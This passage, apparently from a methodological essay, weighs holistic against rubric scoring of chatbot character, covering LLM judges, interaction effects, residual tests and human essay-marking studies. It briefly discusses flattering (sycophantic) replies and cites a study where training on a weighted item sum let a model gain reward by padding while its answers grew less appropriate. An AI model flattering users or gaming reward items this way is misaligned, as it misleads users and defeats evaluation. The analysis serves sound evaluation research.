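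Lazarus and McCleary found some experimental support for this. They briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People came to anticipate a shock at those syllables, yet couldn't identify them when questioned. Polanyi (1966) recounts in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* that the psychologist Eriksen first disputed these results and later confirmed them.

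Polanyi's work supports holistic scoring less clearly than the face example suggests. He wrote in the 1962 paper that taking a whole apart tends to make us lose sight of it, but that putting it back together afterwards deepens our understanding. This supports finishing with an overall judgement, but it also allows scoring items first. He also wrote in the 1966 paper that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge. Deciding whether the remark about every setback being a chance to grow is a lecture takes the same kind of recognition as deciding whether the whole reply is good. Splitting the judgement gives the judge smaller things to recognise, which may be easier to get right, but the judge still has to recognise them rather than measure them.

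A judgement isn't correct just because the judge can't explain it. Most people become very good at recognising faces through years of correction, since anyone who greets a stranger as a friend finds out at once. People who rate character are rarely corrected. Medical diagnosis is one of Polanyi's main examples of tacit skill, yet it was the overall ratings of Einhorn's doctors that failed.

### When qualities interact

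A more precise objection to item scores concerns the adding up. Suppose a user asks four chatbots about a business plan with a serious flaw. One reply is kind and names the flaw. Another names it curtly. A third, the flatterer, is kind and praises the plan. The fourth, a cold evader, says that plans vary and offers no opinion. The ratings here are invented, but the order seems plausible:

| Reply | Raters' overall score | Best additive prediction |
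|---|---|---|
| Warm and candid | 10 | 8.5 |
| Cold and candid | 6 | 7.5 |
| Warm and not candid (the flatterer) | 2 | 3.5 |
| Cold and not candid (the evader) | 4 | 2.5 |

To get the predictions, let $c$ be 1 for a candid reply and 0 otherwise, and let $w$ be the same for warmth. The candid replies average 8 and the others 3, so candour is worth 5 points. The warm replies average 6 and the cold ones 5, so warmth is worth 1. The overall mean is 5.5, and the additive rule that fits best by least squares is

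$$\hat{y} = 2.5 + 5c + w$$

Every prediction is off by 1.5, so the squared errors add up to 9. The squared distances of the ratings from their mean add up to 35. The rule therefore explains $1 - 9/35$, or 74%, of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.86 with the raters. The rule scores the flatterer above the evader, the reverse of the raters' order, even though most developers would be pleased with that correlation.

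Changing the weights can't fix this. An additive rule has to give warmth the same value everywhere, and the raters don't. For them, warmth adds 4 points to a candid reply and takes 2 away from one that isn't candid. An exact formula needs a term for the combination:

$$y = 4 + 2c - 2w + 6cw$$

Simple sums like Dawes's fail here, and they would do the most damage in training. If training starts from the evader, the additive rule gives the model 1 point for becoming warmer, whereas the raters would have deducted 2. The rule gives more points for candour, but if candour is harder to learn, the model may become warmer without becoming more candid.

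Adding a yes/no item $f$ for "uses warmth to avoid an unwelcome truth" easily fixes this, because the sum $4 + 2c + 4w - 6f$ reproduces all four ratings. A rule that adds points for warmth when a reply is candid and subtracts them when it isn't would also reproduce them. A veto on any reply that isn't candid is cruder, because it rejects both the flatterer and the evader without ranking them, but that may be enough for a release decision.

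All of these repairs depend on somebody having noticed the interaction. People have noticed this one, which is why Anthropic's audits measure sycophancy, but ten items make 45 pairs that might interact and twenty make 190, not counting larger combinations. An overall judge is attractive because it could give a low score to a bad combination that nobody has named yet. This works only if the judge responds to the combination as people do. An overall judge that favours warmth will give a flatterer a high score even when no formula is used to combine item scores.

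The size of the problem also depends on how common each kind of reply is. The 74% figure assumes that all four kinds are equally common, and the additive rule would work fairly well for a model that never flattered. But the experiment reported by the Oxford Internet Institute suggests that making a model warmer may produce more flattering replies.

Zou and Xu (2026), in *Creative Quality Alignment*, make the interaction argument about fiction. A character's psychology shapes the logic of the plot, which constrains the tone, which affects the theme. They are right that a weighted sum of separate scores omits such interactions, whatever the weights. They also claim that the sum assumes the dimensions are independent, but this conflates correlation with interaction. Warmth and candour could be closely correlated and still contribute additively to the overall judgement. In the table above, they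 interact even though they are uncorrelated, since each combination occurs once.

Zou and Xu's team had tried a rubric with six main dimensions, each with two or three subdimensions, some of which were divided further. Annotators would conclude that a paragraph didn't work as a whole but couldn't assign the fault to any one subdimension. When they had to assign it anyway, the scores were distorted. Zou and Xu say that three dimensions would have failed for the same reason, but they report no figures for the failure and didn't test a smaller version.

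The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 100 explanations that experts had given in conversation with a questioner. They then measured how much more strongly a story's context favoured the better of two options over the worse. The gap widened on 20 literary pairs (p = 0.041) but not on 20 factual ones. They chose that version of the model from seven partly because of its p-value, so the result probably looks stronger than it is. The experiment included no rubric judge or holistic judge, so it can't show which of them scores better.

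Zou and Xu excluded purely holistic judgements, such as "this sentence doesn't read right", from the training data because an expert can't turn them into reasoning that a model could learn from.

### Whether explaining a preference spoils it

Polanyi thought that attending to the parts could damage the judgement of the whole. Wilson and Schooler (1991) tested something close to this in *Thinking too much*. In one of their two experiments, 49 college students said which brands of strawberry jam they preferred. Students who had analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with experts' ratings of the jams than students who hadn't.

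The second experiment, on 243 students choosing college courses, is closer to rubric scoring. Some students analysed their reasons, while others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither.

Wilson and Schooler propose a different mechanism for each task. Analysing reasons can draw people's attention to poor criteria, which they then use to choose. A good rubric should protect against this, because someone has chosen its criteria carefully. The danger is greater when a language model writes the items and nobody refines them, as Shen and colleagues found. Evaluating many attributes can make judgements more moderate, so that people distinguish less between the options. Careful choice of criteria wouldn't obviously prevent this. Moderation of this kind would produce a respectable average like the form-letter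 reply's.

These results conflict with those of Arkes and colleagues, which mostly favoured separate ratings, but the studies used different tasks and standards of success. Agreement with experts is a reasonable test for jam only if a student can be wrong about which jam is nicer. In a later paper from the same group, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accepted that a change of attitude after thinking about reasons doesn't show that the thinking did harm, and that the new attitude might be better informed. Their argument for harm relies on the assumption that people left to themselves often form satisfactory preferences.

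That assumption fits chatbots better than biopsies. People's unexamined preferences are strong evidence of which model they will enjoy using, but a poor guide to whether the model was honest with them. The students in the experiments were also choosing for themselves, not scoring a transcript against a developer's description of good character.

### What defenders of rubrics reply

In *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, Panadero and Jonsson (2020) examined the evidence for criticisms of this sort. They took 93 excerpts from 27 publications and sorted the criticisms into six themes. With few exceptions, the evidence was neither direct nor strong, and several critics relied on anecdotes or their own experience.

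Many critics also assumed that teachers use rubrics only to award a final grade (summative use), when teachers also use them to help students improve work in progress (formative use). The Chartered College of Teaching's *Revitalising rubrics*, which summarises the review for teachers, lists complaints that rubrics standardise work and narrow the curriculum, that students merely comply with the criteria, and that criteria depend on context. It reports that the complaints supported by evidence largely disappear when teachers use rubrics formatively.

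Lack of evidence counts heavily against a testable claim such as "rubrics narrow the curriculum". It counts less against the interaction argument, which is arithmetic, although someone would still have to measure how often interactions matter. Panadero and Jonsson would presumably agree, since they recommend investigating the limitations of rubrics and deciding on the data.

The defence of rubrics as formative tools applies better to some uses of AI scoring than to others. *Using rubrics for formative purposes* (Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues, 2025) found that in the most successful classroom studies, teachers explained the rubric and how to use it for improvement, and students produced work, received feedback or assessed themselves, and then revised. The closest parallel among LLMs is Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment with peer reviews. But release decisions and published comparisons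 of models are summative. Training looks formative because the model improves in response to scores, but it is also where complying with the criteria becomes most dangerous. A student who writes to the rubric usually still has some idea of what a good essay is, whereas training that rewards only the rubric items gives the model no separate reason to be good company.

### Whether an LLM judge has an impression worth preserving

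Sadler, Polanyi and Broad were writing about people. Their arguments support an overall score from an LLM judge only if the judge responds to something in the reply that its item scores would not reflect.

An LLM can make an overall judgement in a limited sense. When a prompt asks for a score from 1 to 10, the model computes a probability for each possible continuation, and the program prints one of them. Those probabilities can depend on the entire reply at once, without the model working through a list of criteria. Zou and Xu's experiment offers a little evidence that a model's probabilities can reflect a judgement of quality even when the prompt doesn't request one. Before fine-tuning, the context favoured the better literary option by an average of 14.4 on their measure, and this rose to 23.9 afterwards. The result is only suggestive, because the experiment used 20 pairs. On real passages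 from published fiction, the fine-tuned model gave the published wording a lower probability than the original model had. Zou and Xu attribute this to a general narrowing of the model's predictions, since the same happened with news and popular science.

Zou and Xu also warn that an LLM scoring against a rubric may show only that it can write a good justification. It can explain fluently why a passage is profound even when its probabilities are hardly sensitive to psychological realism. Their warning is about rubrics, but it applies equally to a judge that writes a paragraph of reasons and then gives one overall score. If the probabilities contain an impression, a single printed score captures it only roughly. Averaging the possible scores, each weighted by its probability, would preserve more of it.

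*The Tacit Dimension [Book Review]* (1967) objects that Polanyi never justified calling tacit knowing a kind of knowing, and questions whether it is more than behaviour that follows a pattern. An LLM judge's overall judgement doesn't have to count as knowledge to be useful to a developer. It is useful if it follows a pattern that predicts what people will think of a model, beyond what the items predict.

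The more important difference is that a human tester's overall impression is a sample of how people respond to the model. An LLM judge doesn't have to keep using the model, and its overall score is a prediction of how people would respond. When a tester has used a model for weeks and finds it tiresome, that reaction is part of what the developer wants to know, even if it is unfair or other testers don't share it. So the case for listening to overall impressions is strong for human testers even when they can't give reasons, but a judge's impression is useful only if it predicts theirs.

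A judge that reads only one exchange has the same limitation as Fuchs had with the photographs, and asking it for an overall score doesn't show it the rest of the model's behaviour.

An LLM judge has one advantage over a human rater, which is that a developer can ask for its overall score in a fresh call, where no item has directed its attention to the parts. A person who has spent an hour on thirty items can't easily recover a first impression. If a single call asks for both kinds of score, the order matters, because a judge that writes its item scores first has them in its context when it writes the overall one. A developer who wants to know whether the overall score adds anything should therefore ask for it first or in a separate call.

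## The case for keeping both scores, and how to combine them

A developer can keep both scores by asking for the overall score in one call and the item scores in others, so that the item scores don't influence the overall one. On most replies the two will roughly agree. When they don't, as with the form-letter reply that got 5 overall and the equivalent of 7.75 from its items, someone can read the reply and look for the reason.

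Tomas, Whitt and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics*, recommend combining holistic and analytic scoring for university essays. They found that research on which method is better is scarce and contradictory, and argue that a department can use item scores to find out which qualities raise its overall marks. Scoring both ways is a lot of extra work for human markers, but an LLM judge needs only one more call per reply.

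### Testing what is left over

A developer can use a regression to test whether an overall impression contains anything extra:

1. At least two raters independently give each conversation an overall score, and each conversation also gets item scores.
2. A regression finds the item weights that best predict the overall score. The residual is the part that the prediction misses, which is the overall score minus the predicted one.
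3. The developer checks whether the residual repeats. If one rater scores a conversation higher than its items predict, does another rater do the same?
4. The developer checks whether the residual helps to predict something that matters, such as the opinion a panel forms after weeks of use, beyond what the item scores already predict.

Suppose the overall score has a reliability of 0.8 and the items explain 0.6 of its variance. If we scale the variance to 1, random error makes up 0.2 of it. The items can't predict that error as long as their own errors are independent of it, so the 0.6 comes entirely from the repeatable 0.8. This leaves

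$$0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$$

of the variance that is repeatable but unexplained. The residual has a variance of 0.4, half of it repeatable, so the residuals of two raters should correlate at 0.5. If the items had explained the full 0.8, the residuals wouldn't correlate at all, and the overall score would add only noise.

Both inputs are easy to get wrong. A regression with 20 items and 100 conversations will explain about 20% of the variance even if the items are random numbers, so the developer should fit the weights on some conversations and measure the share of variance explained on others. Reliability must be measured as agreement between different raters, not between repeated runs of one judge. Using judges from different companies is better than rerunning one judge, and using human raters is better still. Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges from different companies share many errors.

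### What the repeatable remainder could be

The 0.2 shows only that raters agree about something the item scores don't reflect. That something may be a gestalt signal, for example if raters respond to a combination of qualities such as warmth without candour. But there are more ordinary explanations, which a developer should rule out first.

Errors in the item scores can produce the same figure. Suppose the items cover everything repeatable in the overall score, but their total has a reliability of only 0.75. The total then explains 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 of the variance, which leaves 0.2 of repeatable variance unexplained even though there is no gestalt signal. Dividing the explained share by the total's reliability corrects for this. The corrected share is 0.6/0.75 = 0.8, so nothing repeatable remains. If the total explained the same 0.6 but had a reliability of 0.95, the corrected share would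 be 0.63, and 0.17 would remain.

Collecting a separate set of item scores for each rater also helps. If a developer computes both raters' residuals from one set, the errors in that set enter both residuals and make them correlate. In the example with a reliability of 0.75, the correlation would be 0.5 with shared item scores and about 0.13 with separate ones.

Item scores for character can contain large errors. The 2026 version of *Feedback Forensics* compares how two LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, rate whether various models show a trait more than GPT-4o does. Its scale runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no consistent difference. For casual language, GPT-5.1-Chat scored 0.03 with the Gemini judge and 0.63 with the Claude judge. A regression that used only the Gemini judge's scores could easily leave a residual that actually reflected casual language.

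Raters may also share a bias, such as a preference for long replies. If no item covers length, this bias will make their residuals agree, and the agreement will be weak evidence of quality. *Feedback Forensics* measured how closely preferences track verbosity on MultiPref, a set of 10,000 comparisons of chatbot replies. On the same scale from −1 to 1, the figures were 0.30 and 0.32 for two sets of expert choices, 0.37 for both sets of non-expert choices, and 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo. An LLM judge's residual could therefore predict non-experts' votes simply because both favour longer answers.

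Adding reply length to the regression shows how much of the residual it accounts for. The developer still has to decide whether length should count. Some users may find a longer reply more helpful, and an opinion formed over weeks is a better guide to that than a single vote.

The remaining dull explanation is that the rubric is missing an item. To look for one, a developer can read the fifty replies with the largest residuals, name what they have in common, write an item for it and run the regression again. The new item might well be something like "Reads like a form letter". If the residuals shrink, the overall score reflected something that an item could have measured.

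A developer can show that no item could measure a gestalt signal only by ruling out possible items, so an item that nobody has thought of might still measure it. This hardly matters in practice, because the overall score is worth keeping until someone writes that item.

### Attempts to rebuild overall judgements from parts

For a year, markers in a British university department rated essays on seven criteria, each with a five-level scale, as well as giving the usual overall percentage. Tomas and colleagues analysed the marks for 3,436 exam answers with a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, and ranked the criteria by how much each helped to predict the overall mark.

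The ranking surprised the department, where a team of three lecturers had expected the two criteria for critical thinking to carry 50% of the weight in the second year and 60% in the third. In the actual marks, those criteria carried 32% and 31%. The range and relevance of the literature counted more than any other single criterion, at 27% in both years. Sentence structure and scientific language, which the team had given no weight, together carried 9%. The department has since replaced its overall marks with a formula.

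The weights are only approximate. Five pairs of criteria correlated above 0.7, so it is hard to say which criterion in each pair drove the mark. Markers also rated the criteria alongside the overall mark, so one may have influenced the other. Finally, Tomas and colleagues treated each single mark as the true score. Without a second marker's score for the same answer, nobody can tell whether the part of a mark that the criteria don't explain was insight or error.

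Language models made it possible to discover the criteria automatically. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) compresses people's choices between pairs of answers into a short list of principles. An LLM proposes principles that would explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method then merges near-duplicates and keeps the principles that best predict the choices. Finally, an LLM judge uses the list to predict people's choices on new pairs.

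On ordinary preferences, the judge did about as well with the list of principles as without it. This shows little, because GPT-4o already shared most of the raters' preferences and could have ignored the list. A more informative test reversed every choice, so that the judge had to follow the principles against its own preferences. GPT-4o then agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a list and 66% with one. In a larger repeat, the figures were 34% and 61%. GPT-3.5-Turbo never did better than chance on the reversed choices, even with GPT-4o's list. These models are old, but the results show that a few sentences can capture a good part of the raters' preferences, and that it can be hard to tell how much they capture when the judge already shares those preferences.

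*VibeCheck* (2024) describes a similar tool. It finds traits, or "vibes", on which two models differ, and uses the top ten to predict both which model wrote a reply and which reply people prefer. Making both predictions is useful because a habit can make a model easy to recognise without affecting which replies people prefer.

Tools like these could help find a missing item, but they don't name traits consistently. *Feedback Forensics* ran both tools on 1,000 MultiPref comparisons, and neither gave any trait the same name for experts and non-experts. *VibeCheck* found "Depth of Content" for one group and "Content Depth" for the other, so a person still has to decide which differences are real.

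Of the older studies, *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to keeping both scores. GPT-3.5 answered nine questions about conversations with an IT help assistant, each in a separate call. Eight concerned qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and citations, and the ninth asked how satisfied the user would be overall. For each question, the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to every possible answer. They then trained a small neural network on 741 human judgements of 250 synthetic conversations to predict each person's overall rating from these probabilities.

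With all nine questions, the root-mean-square error was below 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 4, about half that of the LLM's raw overall score. Correcting the overall score alone helped but still worked poorly, so most of the gain came from adding the other eight questions rather than from adjusting for each person's severity. However, Hashemi and colleagues kept the overall question among the inputs, so we can't tell from this result how well the other eight would do without it.

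The newer paper *Feedback Forensics* shows how little of human preference a single trait captures. On 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, structured formatting matched the votes best, at 0.17. Verbosity came next at 0.16, ahead of factual correctness at 0.11. These traits overlap, so their scores can't be added together. Where one reply was more structured than the other, always choosing it would have matched the vote about 62% of the time. Shen and colleagues' full rubrics matched 73.7% of votes on a different set of chatbot answers.

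Whether 74% is a good result depends on how often people agree with one another. If two voters agreed on only 62% of pairs, and all the pairs were equally divisive, a rule that always picked the majority's favourite would match about 74% of individual votes, so the items would be losing nothing. If two voters agreed on 82% of pairs, that rule would match 90%, and the items would be losing a lot. A developer who wants to know whether the items lose anything therefore needs at least two people to judge the same pairs.

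### Rules for combining the scores

A mean is the obvious way to combine item scores, and changing the weights does not easily improve on it. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) reports an experiment that changed only how the judge's verdicts on the items were combined. One method weighted each item by an importance rating from 1 to 5. Others used Shen and colleagues' weights, which count overlapping items less, applied either across the whole list or within groups of related items. None was consistently better. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, Shen and colleagues' weights gained 0.27 percentage points, and with DeepSeek-V4-Flash the importance ratings alone did best. This agrees with Dawes's finding that choosing sensible cues matters more than weighting them.

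Items with equal weights may still affect the total score unequally. Some developers use the judge's probability that a reply meets each item instead of a yes or no. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that the difference in probability between passing and failing replies can then vary from item to item, even if the judge always favors the correct answer. Suppose a judge's probability for "avoids emoji" is 0.9 for replies that pass and 0.1 for those that fail, while for "isn't condescending" it is 0.6 and 0.4. With equal weights, emoji would move the total four times as much as condescension. Character items are probably prone to this, because a judge can be certain that a reply contains an emoji but can rarely be certain that it is condescending.

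A developer can learn the weights from human ratings, as Hashemi and colleagues did, but this takes many ratings, and the learned weights will reproduce the raters' biases. A veto is simpler and suits faults that nothing else should excuse, such as encouraging a false belief in someone who is distressed. But it makes the result depend on a single verdict, so the judge has to be reliable on that item. If a reply must pass ten items and the judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing it on each, the judge will reject about 40% of faultless replies.

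To combine an overall score with an item total, the developer can put them on a common scale and average them. If they correlate with the panel's opinion at $r_1$ and $r_2$, and with each other at $r_{12}$, their average correlates with it at

$$\frac{r_1+r_2}{\sqrt{2+2r_{12}}}$$

In the earlier invented example, the overall score correlated 0.57 with the panel's opinion, and the item total correlated 0.63. If the two scores correlate 0.5 with each other, their average correlates 0.69 with the panel's opinion, better than either alone. The gain disappears if the same errors affect both scores, which is another reason to collect the scores in separate calls. The average hides the gap between the scores, so the developer should report both scores alongside it.

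The last option is to let the judge combine the scores. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this implicit aggregation. The judge reads all the items, each labelled by importance, and gives the reply a single score from 1 to 10. In school assessment terms, this is holistic scoring with a detailed guide. In explicit aggregation, the judge answers yes or no on each item, and a formula divides the total weight of the items that pass by the total weight of all items. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues set the weights by hand, at 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

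Gunjal and colleagues used both methods to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. They describe fixed weighted sums as potentially "brittle" but easier to interpret. In one comparison on 1,000 medical conversations, the model scored 35.9% after training with implicit aggregation and 23.9% after training with an overall score from a judge that had no rubric. So the rubric items helped even though the judge gave only one score. The importance labels seem to have mattered less, since the model did slightly better without them in a separate test (38.8% against 37.2%).

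Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list of general items did worse than items written for each prompt. This is a concern for character scoring, where rubrics are usually fixed so that a model's manner can be compared across many situations. The drawback may be smaller for character, since Gunjal and colleagues were training for good medical and scientific answers. But "is warm" probably does need to mean something different in a conversation about a bereavement than in one about a spreadsheet.

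The implicit method does not give separate verdicts, so a developer who wants to audit them has to collect them as well. It also gives only a coarse score. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a refinement in which two different judges each read the whole rubric and rate the reply from 1 to 5. The method averages each judge's possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, and gives more weight to the judge whose probabilities are less spread out. For example, if one judge averages 4 with a variance of 0.2 and the other averages 3 with a variance of 0.8, the first gets four times the weight and the combined rating is 3.8. This works only if a confident judge is more often right, and a shared bias can make both judges confident and wrong.

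### What training on the combined score does

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the clearest test so far of how the rule for combining items affects a model trained on the combined score. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions that each came with a checklist, and varied the combining rule while keeping the items' wording the same. They measured coverage, which is how many of a question's detailed criteria an answer meets, and appropriateness, which depends on criteria written by doctors and not used in training, such as that an emergency referral must be clear and not buried in text. An LLM judge scored both out of 100.

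| How the reward combined the items | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical items tripled and padding removed | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, with a lower limit on length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups of items that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

With a weighted sum, the model met more of the criteria but gave much less appropriate answers, probably because easy items can make up for a difficult one. The researchers showed that this can happen by editing the untrained model's answers. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9.

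Grouping items, so that the model earns credit only if it passes all of them, reduces this incentive. Suppose a group has weight $W$ and contains two items, warmth and candour, which the model passes independently with probabilities $p_w$ and $p_c$. The expected reward is $Wp_wp_c$, so it rises with $p_w$ at a rate of $Wp_c$. For a model that is candid a fifth of the time, that rate is $0.2W$. In an equally weighted sum it would be $0.5W$, however rarely the model was candid. Too much grouping makes it harder to tell answers apart. When the researchers merged the whole checklist into one pass-or-fail description, every answer received the same reward in about two thirds of the training sets of answers.

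A single score for the whole list recovered 38% of the lost appropriateness, slightly more than grouping did. This supports letting a judge weigh the items together, but the trained model still did far worse than the untrained one. Mahmoud and colleagues, who had reported a similar reversal earlier in 2026, blamed rubrics that leave out important faults. Both explanations could be right, since most of the loss remained after the scoring rule changed. The untrained model's high score is also partly due to caution, since its answers met few of the detailed criteria.

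The study did not score warmth or humour directly, but the changes in the answers are relevant to tone. The model trained on a weighted sum wrote about four times as much as before. When the user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria. A worried parent would probably find such a reply exhausting and impersonal, even if every sentence were true. Cutting answers by 42% hardly improved appropriateness, so length was not the whole problem.

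The damage was smaller in the areas closest to ordinary conversation. Training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, and raised it by 16.0 in writing. Two LLM judges given no rubric preferred the trained model's answers in dialogue and writing, so training on item scores doesn't always make a model's manner worse. In dialogue, as in medicine, a single score for the whole list did better than the sum in every repeated run. A developer who uses character items as a reward has reason to try a single score first, and to keep a separate overall judgement out of training as a check.

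### Scoring the whole as one of the items

A rubric can also score the whole directly. In *PHASE-Tree*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 rate role-playing models from 1 to 5 on how well a line of dialogue fits a character's profile. The character's traits appear in isolation at level 3 and are integrated at level 4. The scale therefore describes in words a difference that defenders of overall judgement often say a rubric can't capture.

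Their example is Chandler Bing from the television series *Friends*, who begins as a sarcastic man afraid of commitment and later becomes a trusting husband. If a model has Chandler joke about commitment in a scene about his marriage, the response would pass a checklist item for sarcasm even though it doesn't reflect how he has changed.

The same scale could apply to a chatbot. The form-letter reply about the missed promotion gives sympathy, then advice, then encouragement, as if from separate templates, which would fit level 3. Reply B says that anyone would be angry and then tells the user not to send the email tonight. It is sympathetic and practical in the same voice, which is closer to level 4.

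In a blinded study of 200 responses, human ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with the GPT-4.1 judge's ratings. That is encouraging for such an abstract quality, but the ratings were of fictional characters with written profiles. A developer would need a similar description of the model's intended character and would have to check the agreement again.

The developer can also repeat the residual test with an integration item added to the regression. If this removes most of the repeatable residual, an item can capture what seemed to require an overall judgement. But the judge may just be giving its overall opinion when it scores the item. The developer can check this by asking for both scores in separate calls. If they correlate about as highly as their reliabilities allow, the item measures the same thing as the overall score, only with better instructions.

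## What studies of human markers found

The residual test only works if people who read the same conversation agree to some extent. Essay markers often agree less than one would hope. *Analytic or Holistic* (Jönsson and Balan, 2018) describes a 1912 study by Starch and Elliott in which 142 teachers marked two English papers out of 100. The marks ranged from 60 to 97 on one paper and from 50 to 97 on the other. Almost a century later, Brimi did a similar study with teachers trained in assessing writing, and the marks ranged from 50 to 93.

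Giving markers criteria is the obvious remedy, but studies have produced conflicting results on whether markers should also score each criterion separately.

### Readers left to their own standards

In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) had 53 readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen. The readers included English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives. They used their own standards because the researchers wanted to study disagreement rather than reduce it. Every paper received at least five different grades out of a possible nine, and 94% received at least seven. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31.

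The average score from nine such readers would have a reliability of about 0.80 by the Spearman-Brown formula. But some of the differences between their scores would reflect taste rather than error. Diederich and colleagues found a substantial core of agreement about which papers were good, much random or purely personal variation, and a few systematic differences between groups of readers.

The researchers found these groups by factor analysis, which correlates every reader's grades with every other reader's and looks for sets of readers whose grades rise and fall together. Five "schools of thought" emerged. *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse to 1985* (Haswell and Elliot, 2019) lists what the researchers inferred from the readers' comments that these schools cared about: ideas, form, flavour, mechanics and wording. Flavour is probably the closest to a chatbot's character.

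Diederich later turned these schools into a marking scale. Haswell (2014), in *Paul B. Diederich?*, describes eight criteria, each scored out of five, then weighted and added up. Researchers used the scale for more than two decades, and it influenced later scales for people learning English as a second language. The five factors had described differences between readers, whereas readers using the scale all had to score every quality. The scale's weights set how much flavour counts relative to mechanics, but the 1961 data could not show which school was right. A developer would face the same problem if some testers wanted warmth and others wanted brevity. Scoring the two qualities separately would make the disagreement visible, but someone would still have to choose the weights.

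Haswell notes that Diederich meant the scale to give teachers a common vocabulary for resolving their differences, not to give a paper a single number. Critics, including Broad and Haswell himself in earlier work, have called the 1961 study reductive. But Haswell and Elliot point out that the study's appendix reports correlations among the factors and a single general factor that accounted for them. They take this as support for the holistic score. A general factor would also appear if good writers tended to be good at everything, in which case a sum of separate marks would capture it just as well.

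Markers also disagree with themselves. Jönsson and Balan cite a 1930 study by Eells in which 61 teachers marked the same history and geography answers twice, 11 weeks apart. On most answers, only about a quarter of the teachers gave the same mark again. Markers are also inconsistent when they score separate criteria. In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2024), graders scored student programs for correctness, elegance, readability and documentation, and one program appeared twice. Of the 22 graders who didn't notice the repeat, only one gave it the same four grades both times. Grades for correctness changed the most, even though it sounds like the most objective of the four criteria.

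### How overall marks became dependable

British examiners made overall marks more dependable by combining several quick ones. From 1940, as Haswell and Elliot recount, the county of Devon had four teachers independently give each essay in its examination for secondary school places an overall mark on a 13-point scale, then averaged the four marks. Stephen Wiseman, who took over the examination, defended the system in 1949. He had often marked school essays by separate criteria and found that the obviously best essay didn't come top, because "the total gestalt is more than the sum of the parts". He still thought separate marks were better for teaching.

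*The Measurement of Writing Ability* (Godshalk, Swineford and Coffman, 1966) did much to make holistic scoring respectable in the United States. Each student wrote five essays, and five readers gave each essay a rapid overall score on a three-level scale. The plan called for the readers to examine and discuss sample papers together first. Godshalk and colleagues found that the scores were reliable and added information that multiple-choice tests missed.

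The 1966 result is compatible with the 1961 one, because the correlation of 0.31 is for two individual readers using their own standards, while a student's total in the 1966 study combined 25 readings by people who were meant to have discussed what they were looking for. The 1966 study does show that an overall score can be dependable without item scores if an examiner can get enough readings. Fast reading made that possible. In *Reliability of Reading of the College Board English Composition Test, December 1963* (1964), 145 readers scored essays by about 80,000 candidates in the week after the test. Each candidate's result was the sum of two readings, so the average reader read about 1,100 essays.

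Having five essays mattered as well as having five readers, because people write better on some days and topics than on others. Douglas Finlayson estimated this effect in 1951 from essays by 197 Edinburgh schoolchildren. With three examiners, the overall reliability was 0.79 for one essay per child and would rise to 0.88 for two. When Diederich examined students at the University of Chicago in the 1940s, a quarter of them got a different score on a second essay three weeks later, and the university later required two essays from everyone.

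This part of the evidence probably applies well to character, because character is defined as a pattern across conversations. A developer with a fixed budget may learn more from scoring extra conversations than from adding rubric items or rerunning the judge on the same transcripts.

### When researchers compared the two methods directly

The earliest comparisons already conflicted. Around 1934, Hartog and Rhodes had ten experienced teachers mark 75 essays by impression and another 75, of similar quality, on separate criteria. Impression marks spread more widely, and the marks on separate criteria were more lenient. A few years later, B. M. D. Cast compared the marking of 12 teachers and found that separate marks distinguished best between candidates, with general impression almost as good. Wiseman preferred general impression. In Ann Coward's 1950 American comparison, only the holistic readers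 were told to spread their scores across the whole scale, so any difference between the methods might have come from that instruction.

*Analytic Versus Holistic Scoring of Science Performance Tasks* (Klein, Stecher and colleagues, 1998) helps explain how such studies can disagree. Readers scored pupils' written answers on hands-on science tasks by both methods. Analytic scoring took much longer, and readers agreed with each other more when they used it. But once the researchers averaged over all the questions in a task, a pupil's holistic score was just as reliable as the analytic one. The two scores also correlated very highly after the researchers corrected for disagreement between readers.

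Both findings can be true because reader disagreement is only one source of error. A pupil may also do well on one question and badly on the next, and better agreement about each answer doesn't reduce that variation. Averaging over questions reduces it and cancels much of the readers' disagreement, so the analytic method's advantage shrinks. A study that reports only agreement on single pieces of work can therefore make separate criteria look more useful than they would be in practice. Klein and colleagues also found that a second reader per answer wasn't worth the cost.

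Waltman, Kahn and Koency (1998), in *Alternative approaches to scoring*, also used science tasks, six from middle schools. The raters overwhelmingly favoured the more analytic of two methods for information on how to improve teaching, which fits Wiseman's view. But both methods were variants of holistic scoring with different formats and training, so the study provides little evidence on the choice between holistic and analytic scoring.

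The numbers in Jönsson and Balan's experiment look like a clear win for the analytic side. They randomly assigned 24 Swedish teachers to two ways of grading four 12-year-olds, each of whom had written four short texts in English. The results were as follows:

| | Analytic group | Holistic group |
|---|---|---|
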